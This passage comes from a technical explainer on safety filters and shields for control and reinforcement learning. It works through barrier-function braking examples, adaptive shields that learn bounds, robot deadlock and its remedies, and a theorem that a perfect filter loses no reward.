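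With 50 m to stop, brakes that achieve 8 m/s² allow a speed of 28.3 m/s, or about 102 km/h. If the filter assumes only 4 m/s², it allows 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, which is 29% less. This percentage is the same at every distance because the permitted speed is proportional to the square root of the braking rate.

A car already travelling at 20 m/s loses time instead. With the correct braking rate, it can drive on for another 25 m and then brake, which takes 3.75 seconds in total. With the assumed rate, it has to brake at once and takes 5 seconds. On an empty road, the wrong assumption doesn't delay the car.

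A real filter also has to allow for the time between its checks. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a train that either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B, and that may have to wait up to T seconds before it can change its choice. The shield permits acceleration only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d.

The first two terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating, and the last is its stopping distance from the higher speed. At 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the train needs 27.5 m if the shield checks ten times a second and 51.3 m if it checks once a second. A faster computer can therefore make a filter more permissive with the same brakes, because it allows more frequent checks.

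### Limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks

Many filters for continuous control use a control barrier function, a function h that measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the braking car, h could be d − v²/(2b). Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, permit an action only if

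dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that increases with h and equals zero at h = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. Some earlier methods didn't let the margin shrink at all, which Ames and colleagues consider too restrictive inside the safe set.

The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed:

minimise (u − u_proposed)² over all u that satisfy the barrier condition.

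For many vehicles and robots, the barrier condition is linear in the control input u, so the search is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related controllers ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and scale-model cars.

A robot starts 10 m from a wall and has to drive to within 0.1 m of it. It can set its speed directly, up to 5 m/s, so without a filter it covers the 9.9 m in 1.98 seconds. Let h be the distance to the wall and α(h) = c × h, where c is a rate per second. Since h shrinks at the robot's speed, the barrier condition limits that speed to c × h.

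With c = 1 per second, the limit has no effect for the first second, until the robot is 5 m from the wall. The permitted speed then falls with the distance, and the robot takes ln(5/0.1) = 3.91 seconds to get from 5 m to 0.1 m. The whole trip takes 4.91 seconds, about two and a half times as long as without the filter. The table shows how the result depends on c.

| c (per second) | Robot starts to slow at | Time to reach 0.1 m | Sharpest deceleration |
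|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 m | 9.21 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 5 m | 4.91 s | 5 m/s² |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 3.11 s | 10 m/s² |
| 5 | 1 m | 2.26 s | 25 m/s² |
| 10 | 0.5 m | 2.06 s | 50 m/s² |

This filter is conservative even though its safe set is as large as possible. The robot can stop instantly, so every position in front of the wall is safe, and the filter's safe set includes all of them. The robot loses time because the filter also restricts how it moves inside the set.

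Only a small part of the delay comes from real robots being unable to stop instantly. A robot that can brake at 5 m/s² could drive at full speed until it is 2.5 m from the wall, then brake steadily and pass the 0.1 m mark after 2.30 seconds. The filter with c = 1 has the same peak deceleration but takes more than twice as long, because it brakes hard only at the start and then more and more gently. The limited brakes therefore account for 0.32 seconds of the delay, and the choice of α for the other 2.61 seconds.

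A designer could avoid the longer delay by choosing α(h) = √(10h), which permits exactly the speeds of a car braking steadily at 5 m/s². But this curve becomes infinitely steep at the wall, so a small error in the measured distance near the wall can change the permitted speed a lot. Ames and colleagues use functions without infinitely steep points in their proof that the filter's commands vary continuously.

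With any fixed c, the robot gets ever closer to the wall but never touches it. At c = 1, each tenfold reduction in distance takes 2.3 seconds. If the task is to press a button on the wall, the robot never finishes it. This is one of several ways a safety filter can cause a deadlock.

### Two safe sets for cruise control

Ames and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. The car weighs 1,650 kg, starts at 18 m/s and has a target speed of 22 m/s. Another car starts 150 m ahead at 10 m/s. The following car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind it, measured at the following car's current speed, and may not accelerate or brake harder than a quarter of gravity.

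The braking limit complicates the safe set because the car has to start braking early enough to keep the 1.8-second gap even if the car in front also brakes. Ames and colleagues derive two versions of the set. The one they call optimal accounts for the required gap shrinking as the car slows. The conservative one has a simpler formula, which requires the gap for the car's speed at the start of braking until the braking ends.

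The formulas show how much we can lose by simplifying. Suppose both cars can brake at up to 0.25 g, and the following car is driving at 22 m/s.

| Speed of the car in front | Distance required by the optimal set | Distance required by the conservative set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 82 m | 118 m |
| 22 m/s | 40 m | 40 m |

When the car comes up behind slow traffic, where the simplification has the largest effect, the conservative set requires 36 m more distance. Once both cars drive at the same speed, the two sets require the same distance.

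In the simulation, the car kept a shorter following distance with the optimal set, and it never violated the 1.8-second rule with either set. The optimal set is optimal only for a model that excludes air drag and rolling resistance. Both help a car slow down, so the true largest safe set is probably slightly larger.

The same team also ran the filter without the braking limit, which was meant to keep passengers comfortable. The car reached its target speed sooner and started braking later, but it exceeded that limit. If comfort is part of the requirement, the time lost to gentler braking results from that requirement.

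### Filters that act only at the edge

Reachability analysis extends the safety game from a grid to continuous motion, treating disturbances such as wind as the opponent. It solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a differential equation for the safety margin the vehicle can guarantee from each state. The states where that margin is not negative form the largest safe set.

The filter then intervenes only at the edge of this set. It would let the robot that can stop instantly drive at 5 m/s up to the 0.1 m mark, so the trip would take only 1.98 seconds. It would let a car with limited brakes drive at any speed from which full braking could still stop it in time.

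Acting so late can make the control jerky. If the agent keeps accelerating towards the obstacle, the filter may brake, release the brake and brake again many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Ames and colleagues point out that chattering can happen when a controller imposes a safety condition only at the edge of the safe set, and they designed the barrier condition partly to prevent it.

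The other drawback is that systems with many state dimensions require heavy computation. Oh and colleagues note that engineers now use neural networks to approximate the result for walking robots, robot arms, air traffic control and high-speed racing cars. The approximate safe set may be too small in some places, which reduces reward, and too large in others, which lets the system enter unsafe states.

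A predictive filter works without computing the whole safe set in advance. At every step it simulates the proposed action and searches for a backup plan that would keep the vehicle safe afterwards. If it finds one, it permits the action. Otherwise it carries out the backup plan from the previous step.

A predictive filter can certify only backup plans that finish within its horizon, the length of time it simulates. Suppose every backup plan must stop the car within 2 seconds. With brakes that decelerate the car at 8 m/s², it can lose at most 16 m/s in that time, so the filter blocks every higher speed, even if the nearest obstacle is a kilometre away. To permit the 28.3 m/s that is safe at 50 m from an obstacle, the filter would need a horizon of at least 3.5 seconds.

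The speed the filter permits depends on the backup plan as much as on the horizon. If the plan only brakes at 4 m/s², the filter permits 20 m/s at 50 m, just as it would if the car could brake no harder. With a plan that can also change lanes, the filter may certify speeds at which braking alone would be too late. The plan can also end in any state that the designer has already proved safe, such as following another car at a sufficient distance, not just at a standstill. This lets a filter with a short horizon certify higher speeds.

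### What the extra caution buys

The examples contain four sources of conservatism, and each has a possible benefit.

| Source | Loss in the examples | What it may buy |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic assumptions about disturbances | 29% of the permitted speed | safety on a bad day |
| Approximate safe set | 36 m of extra distance behind slow traffic | a simpler formula and less computation |
| Weak backup plan or short horizon | no speed above 16 m/s | faster checks, or a gentler ride |
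| Early slowing | 2.61 s on the way to the wall | smooth control and tolerance for errors |

The pessimistic braking rate is worth the lost speed if the road is sometimes wet. Suppose the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road and is doing 28.3 m/s when it is 50 m from the obstacle. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the obstacle at 20 m/s. If the car can't detect whether the road is wet, every safe policy has to allow for the weaker braking, so the loss of speed comes from the safety requirement. If the road is always dry, the same loss is a blocking cost.

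Slowing down early protects against errors the designer left out of the model. If the robot's measured distance to the wall is 0.1 m too large, a filter that stops the robot only at a measured distance of zero lets it hit the wall at 5 m/s. With the barrier condition and c = 1, the robot touches the wall at 0.1 m/s.

The barrier condition can also bring a system back after something has pushed it out of the safe set. Suppose the limit is a painted line instead of a wall, and a person shoves the robot 0.2 m across it. The margin h is now −0.2, so with c = 1 the condition requires the robot to move back at 0.2 m/s or faster. Ames and colleagues prove that a system returns towards the safe set if it also obeys the condition outside it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, study how well this protection works when the model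 of the system is slightly wrong. They also give conditions under which the filter's commands change without sudden jumps.

An approximate safe set is less reliable protection, because its extra margin appears wherever the formula happens to be loose. The conservative set for cruise control adds 36 m behind slow traffic but nothing when both cars drive at the same speed, so a designer who wants a margin for sensor errors in steady traffic has to add it separately.

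### Filters that relax as they learn

Losses from pessimistic assumptions are often the easiest to recover, because a vehicle can measure how it actually responds. Oh and colleagues cite an early proposal by Akametalu and others to treat the unknown part of the dynamics as a disturbance and learn it from data. As the data narrow the range of plausible disturbances, the filter can permit more actions.

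*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and Akametalu, 2017) combines reachability analysis with a check on the model. The filter intervenes when the computed guarantee requires it, or when new observations reduce confidence in that guarantee. The researchers tested it on a quadrotor, using a safety model that treated the aircraft as a single moving point. The quadrotor learned to fly without crashing. When the researchers exposed it to a strong disturbance during flight, it moved away to safety.

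Feng and colleagues use proofs instead of a large reachability computation. A human expert writes a controller that contains bounds on the unknown quantities, and a computer-assisted proof shows that the controller is safe whenever those bounds are correct. During operation, the shield measures how the vehicle responds and tightens the bounds.

In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a fixed point on the track. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration that the agent commands and θ and φ are unknown. Under full braking, u = −B. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, the train is certain to brake at a rate of

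θ_min × B − φ_max

or more. The shield uses this rate in the stopping-distance formula. Suppose B is 8 m/s² and the first bounds are θ_min = 0.6 and φ_max = 0.8. The guaranteed rate is then 4 m/s², and the shield permits speeds up to 20 m/s at 50 m. If measurements later raise θ_min to 0.95 and lower φ_max to 0.1, the guaranteed rate rises to 7.5 m/s² and the permitted speed to 27.4 m/s. Most of the 29% loss disappears, although nothing about the train has changed.

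Another version of the shield handles a track whose slope is unknown and varies from place to place. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, its brakes achieve 1 m/s² on level track, and the steepest possible descent would reduce this to 0.5 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance is then 400 m. Suppose also that the measured slope at the train's position reduces braking by at most 0.05 m/s², and that this reduction can grow by at most 0.0005 m/s² per metre of track. Over the next 400 m, the reduction can reach only 0.25 m/s², so the brakes still achieve at least 0.75 m/s² and the train can stop within 267 m.

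The measurements contain random errors, so no bound is completely certain. The designer sets a safety budget, the total allowed probability that any bound is wrong, and each update uses part of it. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and an update may fail only once in 100 million cases, a single measurement needs a margin of about 0.56 m/s². An average of 100 measurements from the same place needs only about 0.056 m/s². But a moving train can't take them all in one place, and measurements from farther back are less informative about the slope at its current position. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps its last bounds.

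A separate learned policy decides how many measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use. Feng and colleagues withhold the measured values from this policy because it could otherwise keep only the favourable ones and make the shield more permissive than the evidence justifies.

### How much reward the learned bounds recover

Feng and colleagues compared an agent under this adaptive shield with one under a fixed shield and one without a shield. They trained all three with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm for continuous control, and repeated each experiment three times. The two comparison agents also received estimates of the unknown quantities, so any difference in reward comes from what the shield blocks, not from the information the agent receives.

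| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 | 1.3 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 | 0 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 | 0.7 |
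| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 | 25 |

Neither shielded agent ever crashed in training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the gap between the fixed shield and no shield on the fixed hill, about 80% to 90% of it on the varied tracks, and nearly all or more than all of it in the last two tasks.

The result for irregular tracks is the easiest to interpret. A train loses points for every step before it reaches the station and for overshooting it. The unshielded train did not crash in testing on these tracks, so crash penalties can't explain the 4.2-point gap between it and the train with the fixed shield. The adaptive shield reduced this gap to 0.9, which is within the variation between the three runs.

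On the fixed hill, the adaptive agent stayed 1.3 points behind the unshielded one, with very little variation between runs. The remaining loss may come from uncertainty about the slope, from the safety requirement or from imperfect learning. A shield given the exact slope from the start would help separate these causes, but the comparison includes only the three agents in the table. Feng and colleagues also tried two standard inequalities for bounding the measurement error, and on this hill the agent did better with Hoeffding's than with Chebyshev's.

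In the river task, a robot has to find a bridge in the dark with a lamp that lights only its immediate surroundings. The fixed shield never uses what the lamp reveals, so it can't permit a crossing anywhere, and the robot failed completely. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. It had learned to gather the information that made the shield more permissive.

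The aircraft task replaces a worst-case opponent with an aircraft that either follows the standard rules for avoiding collisions or may do anything, and the agent can test which. The fixed shield always guards against the worst case, while the adaptive shield allows a gentler manoeuvre once the evidence shows that the other aircraft is following the rules. The return of 6.7 without a shield is a poor benchmark because that agent crashed 25 times in 10,000 test steps.

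Running the adaptive shield added less than 15% to the training time. Designing it takes more effort, since the four case studies required 32 proofs. Feng and colleagues completed 27 of them automatically or with very little help, and the other five needed up to an hour of an expert's time.

In the example with θ and φ, the model treats both quantities as constant, so the bounds can only tighten during a run. If rain weakens the brakes, the shield will keep permitting speeds that were safe on dry rails. The designer can reset the bounds at the start of each journey, as Feng and colleagues do between training episodes, or let them loosen over time, which gives up some of the recovered speed.

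## Robots that stop: deadlock under a safety filter

The robot that had to press a button on a wall never reached it, because the barrier condition slowed it more and more on the way. It broke no safety rule and lost the entire reward for its task. A robot can come to a halt under a filter for three different reasons:

- The filter has no action left to permit. Suppose two people walk towards a robot from opposite ends of a corridor, and the filter has a separate barrier condition for each. One condition requires the robot to move left at 1 m/s or faster, the other to move right at 1 m/s or faster, and no velocity satisfies both.
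- The robot has safe actions but makes no progress. It may stand in front of an obstacle that it could drive round.
- Several robots block one another. Each could go on if another moved away, but none does.

The proof that a shield always permits at least one action doesn't guarantee that the robot will make progress toward its goal. The permitted action leads to another safe state, but that state may be no closer to the goal. If standing still is safe, the robot can stay parked forever and the proof still holds.

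A filter can still leave the robot with no allowed action if the designer writes one barrier for each obstacle and never checks that all the barriers can be satisfied at once. A filter that kept the robot inside the largest safe set would have kept it out of the corridor before the two people could trap it.

### A round obstacle and a flat wall

A robot that sets its velocity directly stands at (−1, 0), on the edge of a round obstacle of radius 1 m centred at the origin. Its goal is at (3, 0), on the far side. A controller multiplies the remaining displacement by 1 s⁻¹ and so proposes a velocity of (4, 0) m/s.

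Let h = ½(x² + y² − 1), which is zero on the edge of the obstacle. There the barrier condition requires

dh/dt = x·uₓ + y·u_y ≥ 0.

At (−1, 0) this becomes uₓ ≤ 0, so the robot may move backwards or sideways but not forwards. The filter selects the permitted velocity closest to the proposed (4, 0). Standing still differs from the proposal by 4 m/s, while moving sideways at 1 m/s differs by √17, about 4.12 m/s, so the filter outputs (0, 0). Nothing has changed a moment later, so the controller proposes the same velocity and the filter stops the robot again.

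Now suppose something nudges the robot round the circle by a small angle θ. The filter removes the part of the proposed velocity that points into the obstacle and keeps the part that runs along the edge, which gives

dθ/dt = 3 sin θ.

The angle grows, so the robot slides round the obstacle until, at about 109°, it has a clear line to the goal. This takes 1.7 seconds after a nudge of 1° and 4.0 seconds after a nudge of a thousandth of a degree, so ordinary sensor noise would be enough to free the robot.

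A flat wall is a different matter. Suppose a thin wall crosses the robot's path at x = −1 and extends 5 m to either side. If the robot is at (−1, y), the controller proposes (4, −y) and the filter removes the forward part, leaving

dy/dt = −y.

If pushed 0.5 m to the side, the robot now returns to within 2.5 cm of the stuck point in three seconds, and only a push past the end of the wall would free it. It returns because (−1, 0) is the point on the wall nearest the goal, so sliding sideways takes the robot farther away. On the circle, the same point is the farthest from the goal, so sliding sideways brings the robot closer.

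The filter does not block any safe velocity at the point where the robot gets stuck in either case. An agent that proposed a sideways velocity could get past both obstacles, so none of the lost reward is due to blocking. The robot fails because its controller always proposes the straight line and the filter always substitutes the nearest velocity it allows. Relaxing a risk threshold when progress stops, as Jansen and colleagues do, would not help, because the filter already allows the robot to go round.

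### Stuck points that attract the robot

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) studies deadlock in a widely used controller that Ames and colleagues introduced. The controller combines the barrier condition with a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. It computes a small input that keeps the system safe and decreases V. Safety is a hard constraint, but the requirement to decrease V can be relaxed at a penalty, so the robot can stop when progress and safety conflict.

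Reis and colleagues derive where such a system can come to rest away from its goal. For a robot with directly controlled velocity, a point on the edge of an obstacle qualifies only if V and h increase fastest along the same line there. They also prove that the point attracts the robot if

H_V − c·H_h > 0,

where H_V and H_h measure how strongly V and h curve, and c is the ratio of their slopes at that point.

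In the worked example, let V be half the squared distance to the goal. Its curvature is 1 in every direction, and c is 4. The round obstacle's h also has a curvature of 1, so the test gives 1 − 4 = −3. The wall's h has no curvature, so the test gives 1. These signs match the direct calculation, but a negative result doesn't prove that a nudge frees the robot, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

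A round obstacle can also trap a robot if V weights directions unequally. Reis and colleagues simulate a goal at the origin and an obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), with a V that weights sideways error six times as heavily as vertical error. A robot that starts at (4, 4) gets stuck at the top edge of the obstacle, although the straight line from its start to the goal clears the obstacle by about 0.6. The controller corrects the heavily weighted sideways error first, which brings the robot above the obstacle. For motion along the edge at that point, the test gives 6 − 3 = 3, so small nudges don't free the robot.

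This is more serious than the single unlucky line in front of the round obstacle. Robots from a whole region of starting points end up at the same place, so a designer can't count on noise to free them.

### Robots that block one another

Two robots can stop each other without any fixed obstacle. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse robots that each head for their own goal under a barrier filter. They call a robot deadlocked if its filter returns zero velocity while the velocity its controller proposes is nonzero. The filter keeps every pair of robots at least a distance Dₛ apart, and each pair shares the work of avoiding a collision equally.

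Suppose two robots face each other and each has its goal behind the other, all on one line. At first both drive as their controllers propose. One robot's barrier condition then takes effect, and later the other's does too. From then on, the distance D between them obeys

D² − Dₛ² ∝ e^(−γt),

where γ is the rate set in the barrier condition. With Dₛ = 1 m and γ = 1 per second, robots that are 2 m apart when both conditions take effect are 1.07 m apart three seconds later and have almost stopped. Neither ever turns aside, because the proposed velocities and the corrections all lie on the same line. Grover and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the robots' speed settings, so making one robot more aggressive doesn't resolve the deadlock.

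The same result has been proved for three robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each heading for the opposite side. In general, a deadlock resembles a balance of forces in which each robot's goal pulls it forward and the robots at exactly the minimum distance from it push it back with equal strength.

For two robots, these deadlocks take up no volume in the space of possible positions, much like the single stuck point on the round obstacle. In the team's tests with small wheeled Khepera robots, two robots got stuck only if they were perfectly aligned. Sensor noise made that alignment hard to arrange, so the researchers started the test from an artificial deadlock. Three robots, however, got stuck in the laboratory and stayed stuck until someone intervened.

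The number of possible deadlock arrangements grows quickly with the number of robots. Grover and colleagues distinguished arrangements by which labelled robots are at the minimum distance from one another, and found one arrangement for two robots, four for three and 18 for four. Their lower bound, ½(N + 1)(N − 1)!, gives about two million for ten robots. Writing a separate escape rule for each arrangement is therefore impractical, but the count doesn't measure how often robots get stuck.

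### Frozen in a crowd

In 2010, Trautman and Krause described a related failure in robots moving among pedestrians, called the freezing robot problem. According to *L2B* (2020), a paper on robots in crowds, once congestion passes a certain level, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Robots deadlock partly because predictions of where people will be grow less certain over time. Suppose a robot needs a gap of 0.8 m and sees two people ahead with 1.5 m between them. If its filter assumes each person may drift sideways by up to 0.2 m per second, the gap could shrink by 0.4 m per second and be too narrow after 1.75 seconds. If the robot needs three seconds to get there, the filter blocks it. With several people ahead, the areas they might occupy can grow to cover every path.

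Better prediction would reopen that gap, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument from earlier work that even perfect prediction of each person is not enough. People make room for one another. Suppose the two people are only 0.6 m apart and would each step 10 cm aside if the robot came closer. A prediction that leaves out this reaction shows the gap staying too narrow. The robot waits, so the people have no reason to move, and the prediction appears correct.

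Whether the reward lost to waiting is a blocking cost depends on the safety requirement. If the robot must be safe even when nobody makes room, every safe policy has to wait, so the loss is not a blocking cost. If people reliably make room, the filter's model is too pessimistic and the loss is a blocking cost.

### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is a small random push. It frees the robot at the round obstacle but not at the wall. Grover and colleagues reject it for groups of robots because the controller that caused the deadlock resumes afterwards, and the push can violate the safety requirement.

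Reis and colleagues modify V, the controller's measure of progress. When the robot comes near an obstacle, an extra condition rotates V about the goal so that V and h no longer increase along the same line. They prove that no stuck points remain on the edge, and in their simulations every robot from the original starting points reached the goal. V has to be lopsided, because rotating a perfectly round V changes nothing. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a robot reaches the goal, since it could still stop away from the edge or keep circling. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) also locates the possible stuck points and proposes another modified controller.

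A route planner can deal with the wall more directly by sending the robot 5 m along it to its end and then about 6.4 m to the goal, even though the first stretch leads away from the goal. A filter that only selects the nearest safe velocity would never produce this detour.

Grover and colleagues' method first detects when robots blocking one another have stopped short of their goals. The robots then circle one another at the minimum distance until they have swapped places, and drive on. The researchers prove that two robots then reach their goals without getting stuck again, and say that the proof extends easily to three. The three-robot version covers only deadlocks in which all three are at the minimum distance from one another, the only kind that occurred in their tests.

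Right-of-way rules can prevent the deadlock instead. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) specifies how strongly each robot yields to each of the others, without a fixed order of priority. It gives conditions on these preferences and on the robots' controllers under which deadlock cannot occur. The paper's controller may fall short of the barrier condition by a limited amount, which a larger safety margin offsets. The robots therefore keep moving but may have to stay farther apart than originally required.

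In crowds, *L2B* has the robot address pedestrians to clear a path. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot might freeze and steers it away in advance. The paper reports success rates up to 50% higher than with earlier methods and more than 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios, based on simulations and tests with real robots. Because the method works with a learned collision-avoidance policy, these test results don't prove that it is safe in every crowd.

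| Remedy | What it assumes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Random push | a slight displacement is enough | any guarantee of progress, and possibly safety |
| Rotating V | an accurate model and a suitable V | the original path to the goal |
| Route planning | an up-to-date map | computing time, and quick reactions to changes |
| Swapping places | a known arrangement and room to turn | time, and any spare distance between robots |
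| Yielding preferences | robots that follow suitable preferences | space, because of the larger margin |
| Modelling cooperation | people who make room as predicted | safety against people who don't |

A robot can limit the risk in the last row by moving towards the gap to encourage people to make room, but slowly enough that it can still stop if they don't.

### Requiring the robot to arrive

A designer could also write progress into the shield's requirement, most easily as a deadline. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that "reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment. The safety game can therefore handle it, and a maximally permissive shield exists if the deadline is achievable. But the shield has to track the time, which can multiply the number of states by about 1,800 at one step per second.

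When a robot must eventually do something but has no deadline, no maximally permissive shield exists, because a shield that allows every finite delay also allows endless delay. Suppose a robot in a depot can wait or leave at each step and must eventually leave. A shield that allows every acceptable policy can never forbid the robot from waiting another step, since its policy might be to leave on the step after that.

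A shield with a deadline of 10 steps avoids this but blocks the policy that leaves after 11. Every longer deadline is more permissive, so no deadline is the most permissive. Bernet and colleagues prove that there is always a winning strategy that allows every behavior of the memoryless winning strategies. But in the depot, the only memoryless winning strategy is to leave at once, so this result doesn't guarantee the robot any waiting time.

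Delay can also increase reward. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, describe a game in which a player earns reward by staying in one state but must return to another infinitely often. By staying longer and longer between visits, the player can bring its average payoff to 1. If it never stays longer than m steps, the average is at most m/(m + 1), which is 0.9 for 9 steps and 0.99 for 99. Any fixed limit on the delay therefore reduces the achievable reward, though a large limit reduces it very little. Bouyer and colleagues also propose a different measure of permissiveness, the average penalty per step for blocked moves, and prove that a most permissive strategy always exists under that measure.

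### Templates that leave the timing open

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, by Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, describes acceptable behaviour without setting a deadline. A template contains up to three kinds of rules: the agent must never take an unsafe move, it may take certain other moves only finitely often, and if it keeps returning to certain states, it must keep taking at least one move from a group that leads towards the goal. In the depot, the last rule requires a robot that is repeatedly in such a state to leave it repeatedly, but doesn't specify when.

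The templates are maximally permissive for safety alone but not for goals, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose a robot must visit a dock again and again. From a hub it can drive straight there or enter a courtyard, where a gate sends it either to the dock or back to the hub. The template requires the robot to use the direct road infinitely often. A robot could try the courtyard first and use the direct road only after the gate has sent it back. This strategy always meets the goal, but if the gate always sends the robot to the dock, the robot never uses the direct road and so violates the template.

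If the courtyard route earns more, the template makes the robot give up some reward on its direct trips. But these trips can become increasingly rare, so the designer can make the average loss arbitrarily small. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends the method to games where both players move simultaneously, and its templates also exclude some winning strategies.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) turns these templates into a post-shield for a trained stochastic policy. The shield sets the probability of unsafe moves to zero. It also counts how often the agent has passed up a required move and raises that move's probability by γ times the count, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The count returns to zero once the agent takes the move.

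Suppose the policy in the depot waits with 99% probability and leaves with 1%. Without the shield, the robot is more likely than not to have left after 69 steps. With the shield, this takes 12 steps at γ = 0.01 and five at γ = 0.1. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls below a small threshold, so the robot is certain to leave eventually.

Anand and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small γ and a suitable threshold keep the discounted reward as close as desired to that of the original policy, if the agent can meet the requirement from every state. For average reward, the agent must also be able to reach any state from any other. The proof for discounted reward relies on later rewards counting for less, so the shield can delay a visit that lowers the reward until it hardly affects the total. A customer may therefore wait a very long time.

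The operator can therefore change γ while the robot is running. Anand and colleagues suggest a high value when the battery is nearly empty and the robot urgently needs to reach a charging station, and a low one when the robot can safely concentrate on its task. The shield requires a finite model of which moves are possible, but not the probabilities of their outcomes. To use it for the robot at the wall, a designer first has to divide the floor into cells and include the way round the wall among the possible moves.

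## Safety Gymnasium: when filtering costs nothing in the long run

The robot at the flat wall got stuck because its controller kept proposing the same blocked move, but a learning agent can adapt to its filter. Oh and colleagues prove that with an ideal filter and enough learning, such an agent gets as much reward as the best safe policy.

### The theorem

The ideal filter here is their "perfect" one, which guards the largest safe set and replaces only unsafe actions. The theorem has three parts:

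1. Whatever the agent proposes during training, it never leaves the largest safe set.
2. If a learning algorithm converges on every Markov decision process with fixed rules, bounded rewards and discounting, it also converges under the filter.
3. If a policy earns within ε of the highest possible return under the filter, it is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place when the policy runs.

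For the delivery robot, part 3 means that F equals S, so the robot loses no reward to blocking, although it still loses reward to the safety requirement.

In grid worlds, this equality already follows from the proof for maximally permissive shields. Oh and colleagues extend it to continuous states and actions and add the results about learning.

### The proof

As in the safety game, Part 1 holds because the filter never carries out an action that could take the system out of the set.

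For part 2, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter carries out φ(s, a), and the agent receives the resulting reward and next state. The agent therefore faces a Markov decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so the usual convergence proofs apply.

Part 3 compares two problems. In one, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may propose anything and the filter corrects it. Let V(s) be the highest expected return from state s. In the first problem,

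V(s) = max over safe actions a of [r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′)],

and in the second,

V(s) = max over all actions a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows the action actually carried out.

The filter blocks every unsafe action and lets every safe one through unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. In cell 3 of the corridor, for example, the agent can propose left, stay or right. If the filter replaces right with left, the three proposals lead to left, stay and left, so the best the agent can do is the better of left and stay.

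Both problems therefore have the same equation for V. It has only one solution, because putting two different guesses for V into the right-hand side gives results at most γ times as far apart as the guesses. So the highest return is the same in both problems. A policy under the filter earns what its corrected actions earn in the first problem, so if it falls ε short of the highest return, those actions fall short by the same amount.

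We also have to prove that the list of safe actions includes every action a safe policy might take. Suppose a policy could stay safe forever from some state outside the largest safe set. The states from which it stays safe would form a safe set, and adding them to the largest safe set would give a larger one, which is impossible. So every policy has some chance of failing from any state outside the set, and no safe policy takes an action that might lead there.

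The choice of replacement action doesn't affect the highest achievable return. If the filter replaced "right" with "stay" instead of "left", the agent could still get either action by proposing it. The choice can matter a great deal for a policy that isn't optimal under the filter, such as the fixed controller at the wall.

A policy trained without the filter can fail in the same way. If the delivery robot learned to use the market and then receives a filter that makes it wait whenever it tries to enter, it may stand at the edge all day. Oh and colleagues call their task policy agnostic to the filter, meaning only that the agent needs no information about the filter. The agent still has to train with the filter in place.

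The filter also has to stay in place afterwards. If an agent in cell 3 proposes going right and the filter always sends it left, the agent has no reason to change its proposal, so it could walk into the stairwell once the filter is removed.

### What the theorem assumes

Some of the assumptions are technical conditions that make the expected values well defined. The others restrict where the theorem applies.

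| Assumption | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| A largest safe set exists and isn't empty | the corridor with two-cell gusts |
| Every episode starts inside it | a car already too close to an obstacle to stop |
| The environment's rules and rewards stay the same | brakes that weaken in the rain |
| Later rewards count for less | a task scored by its long-run average reward |
| The agent observes the state | the rover with the noisy fuel gauge |
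| The filter is perfect and never changes | a shield that tightens its bounds as it measures |

When an assumption fails, a designer can sometimes make it hold by adding information to the state. For instance, if the state includes the current bounds of an adaptive shield and the agent can observe them, a change in the bounds is a change of state.

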